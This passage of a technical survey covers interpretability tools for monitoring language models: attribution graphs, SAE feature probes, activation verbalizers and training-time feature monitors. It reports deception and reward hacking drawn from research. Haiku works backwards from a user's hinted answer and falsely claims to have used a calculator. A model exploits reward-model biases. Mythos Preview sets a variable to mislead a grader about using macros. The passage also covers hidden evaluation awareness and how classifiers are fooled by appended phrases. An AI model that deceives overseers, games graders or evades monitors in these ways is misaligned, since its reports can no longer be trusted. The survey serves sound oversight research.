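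The example also shows why the last step of the procedure matters. Halving "expected result" to 1.5 would reduce the second feature's input to 0.75, below its threshold, and the logit would fall by 2.55. If halving the cause halved the effect, the logit would fall by only about 1.4. A graph describes one run of the model, and its edges become less reliable as an intervention moves further from that run.

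### Testing the graph on the real model

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes "36+59=". One group of features computed the last digit, and another estimated the size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one 9 + 9 would give. Reversing the features for the 9 in 59 fit this pattern less well, producing 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

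Across many pairs of features, the graph's influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The scores are good enough for choosing which connections to test, but they can't replace the tests. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in its transcoder version, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The differences grew from layer to layer, and the predicted size of an effect became especially unreliable.

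### Comparing stated and actual reasoning

Anthropic's researchers used these graphs to check whether Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation. In one problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as its explanation implied.

In another example, Haiku had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. In the graph, the "8" came from features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to an intermediate result that would produce it. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5, Haiku's response moved away from 0.8.

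When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation. This absence is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning found when an answer was suggested, because the transcoders might have missed a calculation.

The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer. Haiku's reasoning on the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion, while on the square root problem it always ended at the correct answer. Changing the hint takes minutes and needs no access to activations, so an investigator who already suspects a hint should try that first. Graphs are more useful when nobody knows which part of a long context influenced the answer, but the published examples don't test this, because the researchers already had a clear guess about what they would find when they chose the problems.

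### Plans a few words ahead

Ideally, a monitor would detect a plan before the model acts on it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for such plans in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has a representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later and to choose earlier words that fit it. The definition is deliberately strict because a probe could easily predict the future tokens of a model writing 0, 2, 4, 6, even though the model doesn't need to plan to write them.

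One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should write "an" only because "accountant" comes next. The smallest two models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. The largest model's graphs contained features for "accountant" at the word "is", before it had written either word. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made "an" much more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the "accountant" features worked partly through other features that determine the article.

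Longer plans were rare. The researchers had the models write the second line of rhyming couplets, then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The largest models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but they didn't change the earlier words to make it easier to reach, so they had chosen a rhyme without building the line around it. In a comparable test, Claude 3.5 Haiku did build the line around its rhyme. Its features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed them, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

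These plans cover a phrase or a line of verse, far less than an agent would need to conceal a goal over hundreds of steps. The models are also small by current standards, and planning ability grew with size, so the results are a poor guide to how far ahead a frontier model plans. The results do show that features can represent a plan before any of it appears in the text. Hanna and Ameisen still consider monitoring such plans with graphs a significant technical challenge.

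### Classifying steps by the shape of their graphs

In all these cases, people read the graphs. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, instead trained a classifier to recognise wrong reasoning steps from them. They trained a TopK transcoder for every MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, built a graph for each step of the model's reasoning, and pruned it to about 80% of the influence. They then summarised each graph in a fixed list of numbers of three kinds:

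- **Overall measures:** the number of active features, and the probability and uncertainty of the model's next token.
- **Node measures:** the average, maximum and spread of the features' values and influence, and how many features are active at each layer.
- **Shape:** how densely connected the graph is, and whether a few nodes act as hubs.

The classifier used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The classifier doesn't use the meaning of any feature.

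The researchers tested it on expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not", on arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and on GSM8K. For the two artificial tasks, they kept a step only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check agreed on whether it was correct. For GSM8K, the larger model supplied the labels, and people reviewed a substantial part of them. The table compares the AUROC of their method with that of the best baseline of each type.

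| Method | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on output probabilities | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| Change in activations from layer to layer | 0.536 | 0.694 | 0.565 |
| Probe on the step's average activation | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| Attribution graph | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |

The graphs did best on all three tasks, and their advantage on arithmetic held as the expressions got longer. But the classifier would raise too many false alarms to be used as a monitor. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, it would flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two tasks. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps were wrong, so nearly every flag there would be a false alarm.

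The baselines are also weaker than they could be. The probes did little better than guessing, perhaps because averaging over a step hides the few tokens where the error occurs. The comparison includes the model's output probabilities but not a language model that reads the step and judges it. Such a judge supplied the GSM8K labels, so it would be an obvious alternative that needs much less compute.

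It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes. On arithmetic, removing the measures of the graph's shape reduced the AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the node measures reduced it to 0.883, but these include both influence scores, which require the graph, and feature values, which a monitor can record without it. A classifier trained on feature values alone would have been a useful comparison.

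Transfer between tasks was poor:

| Training data | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |

A classifier trained on arithmetic was worse at judging GSM8K than a simple score based on output probabilities, even though GSM8K problems consist largely of arithmetic. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this, but a developer can't collect examples of every task an agent might attempt. The classifier seems to learn what errors look like in a particular kind of problem rather than a general sign of faulty reasoning.

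Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to correct errors. In the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 too early. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers used the graph to find a very active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set that feature to zero and let the model continue, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 and then the correct answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

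These two cases show that the features affected the mistakes, but they don't validate the classifier in general. It isn't surprising that suppressing a multiplication feature just before the output stops a model from multiplying. The method also worked only because the researchers knew which operation should come next. The researchers call the method a proof of concept and say it is too computationally intensive for a practical verifier.

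### Locating a failure in an agent's memory

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents that store facts between conversations. Such an agent extracts facts from a conversation, then decides whether to add, update or delete stored facts, and later uses the stored facts to answer questions. When an answer is wrong, the text often doesn't show which operation failed. In one case, the smallest Qwen3 model overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking.

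The researchers made 200 graphs for each operation in each model, using only cases where the operation succeeded. In the smallest model, removing the ten main features for deciding what to do with a fact lowered the probability of the model's choice by 26 percentage points more than removing random features did. For extracting the fact, the difference was under one point. The model apparently had a working mechanism for changing its memory before it had one for representing what it was changing, which would explain errors like the one about the car.

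A diagnostic based on these features identified the failed operation in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the agent's logs and 67.4% for a probe trained on labelled activations. Its three-percentage-point advantage over the log reader is small for the effort involved. The diagnostic also assumes that someone already knows the agent has failed, so the result supports using graphs to explain failures more than to detect them.

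### What an investigator gains

Anthropic tried attribution graphs as a practical tool in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, along with SAE features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An earlier experiment by its researchers most clearly shows the main advantage of attribution graphs over a list of active features.

Researchers studied a model that others had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. A feature representing these biases was active on all 100 short chat prompts in a test, but on only one when the researchers removed the chat format. A monitor on this feature would flag every conversation, so an investigator could learn nothing about a particular answer from seeing the feature active.

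When someone asked for a one-line poem, the model added an unrequested rhyme about the poem, a behavior the reward model supposedly rewarded. In the graph for the first word of this addition, features for reward-model biases contributed to the word through features for adding an afterthought. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

When someone asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate", another supposed preference of the reward model. Ordinary cooking features contributed most to this answer and the bias features only a little, but reversing the bias features changed it to "vegetables". A weak edge can still change the answer when the decision is close, so an investigator shouldn't dismiss one without testing it.

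If an agent is flagged for deleting a test, a graph could similarly show whether the deletion traces back to the user's instructions, a remark about grading, or text on a web page, each of which would call for a different fix. A graph explains only one output token, and deleting a test takes several, so the investigator first has to choose which token to trace. The best choice is probably the first one that commits the agent to the deletion. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that an investigator could instead trace a direction in the activations that represents a broader action, such as refusing a request, but they note that little work has done this.

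### What the graph leaves out

The error nodes are often large. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the text through features, and only 37% with per-layer transcoders. The problem is worst on unusual text, which is the kind attackers write. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd capitalisation and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

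Freezing attention causes a different kind of failure, in which a graph can look complete but omit the decisive step. For example, Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features on the letter B but didn't show how the model selected 1945, because that selection worked by directing attention to the correct option.

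Freezing attention can reverse the result of a test. In one jailbreak, Haiku began to give dangerous instructions and then refused at the start of its next sentence. Suppressing the features for a new sentence made it refuse more directly when attention was frozen, but made it continue with the instructions when attention could change. Investigators should therefore repeat important interventions with attention unfrozen, as it is in the deployed model.

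Graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If the model makes up a fact because a name seemed familiar, the explanation is that such a feature didn't fire, but the graph doesn't include that feature. The investigator can compare the case with a similar one in which the response was "I don't know", but only if they think to do so.

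Larger models may be harder to summarise in a small graph. In Mao and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, removing the top ten features for extracting facts had nearly the full effect. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect kept growing, from 22 percentage points with ten features removed to 36 with a hundred.

For these reasons, a graph that shows a suspicious connection, confirmed by intervention, is much stronger evidence than a graph that shows none. Anthropic's researchers warned that their method would quite likely miss computations that matter for safety.

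### The cost of each graph

Free tools for making graphs are available for some open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a library and an online viewer, and according to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations have since replicated and extended the work. If a model has no transcoders, they must be trained first. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the cross-layer type for a nine-billion-parameter model takes roughly 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

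Making each graph takes far more computation than recording features. The program works backwards through the model from every feature it traces, so the work grows with the number of active features. Haiku's largest dictionary has about 235 active features per token, or 2.35 million for a trajectory of 10,000 tokens. Programs therefore trace only the most influential features, 4,096 in Mao and colleagues' study. At that limit, making a graph for each of the 10,000 tokens would still take about 41 million backward calculations, though a GPU can do many at once.

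People's time is the tighter limit. Anthropic's researchers report that when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours. Testing that understanding takes longer. If a monitor raised 50,000 false alarms per million trajectories and each took an hour and a half to investigate, a million trajectories would require about 75,000 hours of work, or roughly 40 years for one full-time investigator.

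At present, attribution graphs are therefore realistic only as a second look at a small number of serious alarms. A monitor might still be able to continuously check a single connection that an earlier investigation has confirmed, such as the one from "expected result" to "typing in the answer". It would multiply the source feature's value by the strength of the link, using attention weights that the model has already computed, and alert someone when the contribution is large. This would take little extra computation, but a developer would first have to show that it catches more cases than watching the two features separately.

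## Comparing a feature monitor with simpler and newer readouts

Developers who have labelled examples of a behaviour can train a linear probe directly on the activations, without a feature dictionary. In the fairest comparisons so far, such probes detect known concepts at least as well as SAE features on average. Features are more useful for working out what a model or a probe is responding to, although language models that describe activations in plain words are now an alternative for this.

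### A feature is a probe found without labels

A linear probe gives an activation x the score:

s = w · x + b

Training adjusts the direction w and the offset b until 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) is close to 1 on activations labelled bad and close to 0 on harmless ones.

A ReLU feature has the value max(0, e · x + b), where e is its encoder row. A monitor that raises an alarm when this value exceeds a threshold t therefore checks whether e · x + b > t, as a linear probe with direction e would. A JumpReLU feature works the same way, except that the alarm threshold can't usefully go below the feature's own threshold. The main difference from a probe is that the feature's direction was learned by reconstructing unlabelled activations rather than by separating labelled examples.

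An SAE probe adds up several features, each with a learned weight:

s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b

If the features had no cut-off, each value would be a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and so would the total. The SAE probe would then be an ordinary linear probe limited to fewer directions. The SAE probe's possible advantages come from the cut-off, which removes weak background values, and from learning perhaps 16 weights instead of several thousand.

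### Few labels and rare cases

Having fewer weights should help most when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, including tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and judging whether one sentence implies another. Their main experiments used activations from the last token at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

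With dozens of SAEs to choose from, one will beat the baseline on any given test set by luck. The researchers therefore chose the method for each dataset by its performance on separate validation data, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final test result. With up to 1,024 training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes lowered the average AUROC slightly. It also didn't improve the average with as few as two training examples, or when one class made up only 5% of the data. When they flipped up to half of the training labels at random, logistic regression on raw activations still did better on average than an SAE probe.

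Misbehaviour data is more imbalanced, with a handful of confirmed cases and thousands of harmless ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained 13 kinds of probe, some on features and some on raw activations, using one to ten positive examples. The two tasks were detecting spam emails and detecting dishonest answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave under pressure to questions it had answered correctly without pressure.

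Using all the available negative examples, instead of only as many as there were positive ones, raised the five best probes' recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 points on dishonesty. Doubling the number of positive examples with spam emails written by GPT-4o mini raised recall by another 10.4 points, about as much as doubling it with real emails. Adding more synthetic spam made most probes worse, but SAE probes kept improving even at ten or twenty times the original number.

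These results weaken the argument for using features when labels are scarce, since a developer with three confirmed cases can improve a raw probe just by adding harmless logs as negative examples. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the benefit didn't clearly carry over to text messages, where the extra negative examples reduced recall by 3.1 points.

### Reading one token or all of them

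SAE probes looked better in some earlier work, mostly because of pooling. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus et al., 2024) reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on recognising harmful questions about bioweapons. Classifiers using each feature's maximum over the whole prompt did as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by a language model, but slightly worse than those using raw activations from Claude 3 Sonnet on prompts written by people.

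For the raw activations, they had taken the maximum of each entry separately, which makes little sense because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. Suppose one text has the activations (3, 0) and (0, 4), and another has (3, 4) and (0, 0). The maximum of each entry gives (3, 4) for both texts, so no probe on these maxima could tell them apart. A feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a maximum of 3.2 on the first text and 5 on the second.

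Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns where to look as well as what to look for:

s = Σ_t a_t (x_t · v), where a_t = e^(x_t · q) / Σ_u e^(x_u · q)

Here x_t is the activation at token t, and q and v are learned directions. The direction q sets how much weight each token gets, and v supplies the score. If one token out of 1,000 has a value of 10 along q and the rest have 0, that token gets 96% of the weight, compared with 0.1% in a plain mean.

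They then counted how often features beat the baseline on a random selection of their datasets:

| SAE probe | Baseline on raw activations | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last token and attention pooling | 8.7% |

The paper describes selecting 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they are based on very few cases. Still, features seem to do well when they can use the whole text and the probe can use only its end, and this pattern explains much of the disagreement.

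*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summed each feature's values over all tokens, then set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. On tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and toxic language, these features reached an F1 above 0.8 and beat both a word-counting method and a probe on raw activations. But the probe read only the last token, which may explain part of the features' advantage over it. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried reducing features to ones and zeros and found no significant benefit.

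The best evidence for SAE probes comes from OpenAI's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). The study used a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 features, trained on 144 billion tokens that were not chosen for the tasks. It tested detection of harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes with 1,000 features and maximum pooling generally beat last-token probes on raw activations. With plenty of training data, SAE probes with ten features were competitive on harassment. SAE probes did not have this advantage on sentiment when training data was scarce, probably because the last token already carried most of the relevant information and pooling mainly added noise.

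Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when a developer has plenty of labelled data and the resources to train a dictionary, but not to run extra passes through the model. Taking the maximum or mean of raw activations didn't help, but they didn't try attention pooling. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for reading the whole text than for using an SAE to do it.

| Study | Features read | Main raw-activation baseline read | Better on average |
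|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | All tokens (maximum) | All tokens (maximum of each entry) or last token | Features on synthetic prompts, raw activations on human ones |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token | Last token | Raw activations |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All tokens (sum) | Last token | Features |
| Tillman and Mossing | All tokens (maximum) | Last token | Features on most tasks |

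### New languages and formats

A monitor has to work on text unlike its training examples. Bricken and colleagues got their most striking result when they tested this by translating their synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoding them in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. On these prompts, features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. However, the dictionary that supplied the features was trained on a mix containing 90% biology text, which a developer could only arrange after deciding what to monitor.

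Later studies mostly found the opposite. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on eight datasets and tested them on altered versions, for example in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature was labelled "mentions of living rooms", with no reference to language, but its AUROC for recognising the phrase "living room" fell from 0.99 in English sentences to 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase at all, and it was weaker in all 15 other languages tested than in English.

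When Tillman and Mossing trained on English and tested on other languages, SAE probes also generalised worse than last-token probes. The results were closer when they trained on one type of conversation and tested on another. Tillman and Mossing describe negative results that Google DeepMind published in 2025 as broadly similar, with SAE methods rarely beating the best alternative and generalising worse to new kinds of data. The Google DeepMind study isn't fully independent of the one with 113 datasets, whose senior author was Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda.

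A probe can learn the quirks of its training set, and a feature dictionary also has quirks that come from its own training text. A feature that stands for a concept should in theory carry over to new text better than such a probe, but the dictionary's quirks can reduce this advantage. Anyone who builds a monitor from staged misbehaviour should therefore test it on real agent logs, whichever method they choose.

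### Asking the model a question first

A prompted probe avoids the pooling problem differently. The developer adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and the probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. To answer the question, the model has to bring the relevant information together at that token. In Tillman and Mossing's tests, this was generally the most accurate method with few training examples and about as good as SAE probes with many. Adding SAE features brought little further improvement.

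Asking a language model to judge a text requires another pass through the model for each text. If the model judges its own output, there is also a security risk, because the question could lead a deceptive model to hide what it did. A probe or feature that reads the activations from the original run doesn't introduce this risk, because it doesn't require questioning the model.

Asking GPT-4o a yes-or-no question and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" was a strong baseline that needed no training examples, and the researchers think better instructions or a reasoning model would improve it. They also report informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for content moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods. Developers monitoring a well-understood category such as harassment should probably start with such a model.

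### Describing activations in words

An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it. Earlier versions learned from questions with known answers, so they needed examples for which researchers already knew what the activation contained. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement in May. A natural language autoencoder works like an SAE, but its bottleneck is a piece of text instead of a list of features:

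1. Record an activation h, usually about two thirds of the way through the model.
2. Give it to the verbalizer, a copy of the model that receives h in place of a word and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the explanation to the reconstructor, a second copy that stops at the layer h came from. It outputs an estimate ĥ.
4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the error ‖h − ĥ‖², and train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning to write explanations that lead to a small error.

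An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a mid-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance, and by the end of training they explain 60% to 80%. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Claude 3 Sonnet reached similar levels, though on other models and layers.

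The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the method was developed partly to produce outputs that are easier to read, since SAEs and attribution graphs still produce complex ones that someone has to interpret. The method generates about 500 tokens for every activation, or five million to cover every token of a 10,000-token trajectory. That rules out applying it to every token of a long agent log, whereas a probe or a feature needs only one dot product per token.

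### Suspicions the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if a grader model found a reference to a test in any of them. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

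By this measure, Opus was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of these ten, Opus never mentioned being tested. The measure also flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can check directly what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect it. Steering Opus towards a direction representing being tested raised the measured awareness, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate. A transcript is flagged if the grader flags any of 50 explanations, so a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand would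 wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Random sampling can also miss a brief thought. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, it mentioned being tested more often than the verbalizer detected it.

A case from the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows what a verbalizer could add to a monitor. In a training transcript, the model had been told not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True at the top of its script. The output contained no reasoning about this. The verbalizer described the model as thinking about a grader and regarding the variable as a way to mislead it. A feature monitor could flag the same behavior only if its dictionary had a suitable feature and someone had chosen to watch it.

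The researchers tested that limitation on the model trained to exploit a reward model's biases. They trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder on general text that excluded the documents that had taught the model about these biases, then gave them to AI agents that had to find the cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data, but the SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An SAE in Anthropic's earlier work did have such a feature, but its training text had included the documents.

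The verbalizer has one advantage in this comparison, because it starts as a copy of the suspect model and its weights already contain the knowledge. Its results also depended on the layer. When trained at a layer two thirds of the way through the model, it described the individual habits but not the connection between them.

### When the description is wrong

Verbalizers also generate false claims. For a passage about Korean history, one explanation referred to a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and false claims were usually related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

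A monitor would use the verbalizer for claims about the model's thoughts, which are harder to check than claims about the text. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer a motive that the activation doesn't contain. A feature's label can also be misleading, but it doesn't change from token to token, and the feature's value comes from a fixed calculation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so they trust those claims more. They also deleted each claim and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average, but the difference was too noisy to judge a single claim.

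Features can provide a better check. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance, and they referred to deception only at the final answer. An attribution graph supported the idea that Opus had worked out the answer in advance, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool call and contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did. Without the graph, an investigator might have concluded from the word "deception" that Opus had planned to mislead the user.

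### The J-lens

The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, is a cheaper way to get words out of an activation. Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in 2026. It estimates what a mid-layer activation inclines the model to write, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer l, the J-lens uses a grid of numbers:

J_l = average over t of Σ_{u ≥ t} ∂h_{L,u} / ∂h_{l,t}

The derivative measures how a small change in the stream at layer l and token t affects the stream at the final layer L and token u. The sum covers the current token and all later ones, and the average covers ordinary text. Multiplying an activation by J_l converts it into the form the final layer uses, and the model's output weights then give a score for every token in its vocabulary.

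Suppose the model outputs "cheat" when its final-layer activation points along (0, 1), and the layers between the middle and the end usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 2). Applying the output weights directly to a mid-layer activation of (1, 0) gives "cheat" a score of 0. The J-lens accounts for the usual effect of the later layers first, so it gives a score of 2.

The result is a dictionary with one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction is already labeled by its token, and estimating the directions doesn't require an SAE. But a concept that no single token expresses, such as hard-coding an answer to pass a test, has no direction of its own.

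In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues used the J-lens to build VERITAS, a detector of unfaithful reasoning (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). They paired faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same question, divided each into five phases, and computed the average difference in activations between the two kinds at every layer and phase. They selected the tokens, including "text", "provided" and "assess", whose J-lens directions best matched these differences. A logistic regression classifies a new chain of thought by how strongly its activations match these directions, where the matches occur, and how they change across layers and phases.

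On five datasets, VERITAS had an average balanced accuracy of 0.749 with Qwen3 4B and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful cases that the detector gets right, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes on the last token of the chain of thought averaged 0.637 and 0.644, respectively. VERITAS had a smaller advantage over the best baseline for each dataset, averaging about four percentage points with Qwen3.

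The probes read one layer, while VERITAS reads many layers throughout the text, so this comparison has the same weakness as the early comparisons that favoured SAE features. The language models used as judges were also weak. They had at most eight billion parameters and gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

A more serious problem for monitoring is that most of the chains of thought came from other models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Qwen3 and Llama only read them. The detector therefore mostly measures how the reading model responds to a text, and can't pick up anything that the original model computed but didn't write down. On BonaFide, the dataset where VERITAS scored highest, a chain of thought counts as faithful if it says the model followed a misleading hint. Someone with access to the hint could judge that from the text alone.

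VERITAS also lost accuracy on new kinds of question. Trained on one of four datasets and tested on another, it kept 88% to 90% of its original score. With Qwen3, the score fell from about 0.72 to 0.64, losing more than a third of its advantage over guessing. VERITAS is still an interesting alternative to SAE features, but nobody has yet compared the two on a model's own reasoning.

### Where features are worth having

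In his December 2026 update on his team's priorities at Anthropic, Lindsey calls for faster work on monitors that read activations, but these monitors don't need SAE features to trigger an alert. For a known behaviour with some labelled examples, current evidence favours starting with an attention-pooled probe and using features to help with the supporting work.

Feature monitors can help find things that nobody has labelled, or that someone has labelled wrongly. Kantamneni and colleagues examined a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and found a feature that seemed to fire on bad grammar. It often disagreed with the labels, which were often wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote much more often than a raw probe trained on the original labels did. A direction learned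 without labels should help here because it can't learn the labellers' mistakes. However, the researchers later found that they could have identified the same sentences with logistic regression.

Features can also explain an alarm from a raw probe. An SAE splits an activation into features, a constant and an error, so the probe's score splits in the same way:

w · x = Σ_i f_i (w · d_i) + w · c + w · ε

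Suppose a probe for tampering with tests gives a step a score of 3, leaving out the constants:

| Source | Feature value | w · d | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test file is open | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Being graded | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 0.6 |

Most of this score comes from the open test file, so the alarm is probably false. But this explanation is only reliable if the features reconstruct the activations well. Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the features. If most of the score comes from the error, the features can't explain it, and it might be worth running a verbalizer on that one token.

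The most convincing use of features is to look for weaknesses in a probe before anyone else does. Bricken and colleagues found that their feature classifier treated a feature for academic formatting instructions as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. The feature fired on phrases such as "aim for 2000 words", which were more common in the harmless training examples. When they added each of three such endings to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled nearly all of the 900 results harmless. The same endings fooled a classifier trained on raw activations, which had learned the same false clue with no visible sign of it. When the researchers used the raw classifier's largest weights to look for a weakness, they found polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which did not often fool either classifier.

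## Running a feature monitor during training and in deployment

During training, developers can use a monitor to score transcripts in batches, and a flag may lead them to repair a faulty training task. In deployment, the monitor may have to stop an agent before its next command runs. The main published example of a feature monitor, from Anthropic, was used during training. Companies that describe their deployed monitors mostly seem to use plain probes.

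### Anthropic's training monitor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave access only to partners working on cybersecurity defence. In the model's system card, Anthropic describes how it monitored features during post-training, the stage in which a model that can predict text learns to act as an assistant:

1. Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through.
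2. Researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted). An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for these concepts and identified matching features. The researchers added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
3. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and calculated each feature's maximum over each transcript.
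4. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set, a collection of transcripts that establishes how high the feature normally goes.
5. A pipeline based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters in which the feature fired for an uninteresting reason, for instance because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character.
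6. They filtered the remaining clusters for concerning behaviour and read the worst ones themselves.

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 transcripts, and the tenth-highest of their maximum activations for a deception feature is 6.2. The monitor would flag a new transcript in which the feature reaches 7 on a single token, even if it is zero on every other token.

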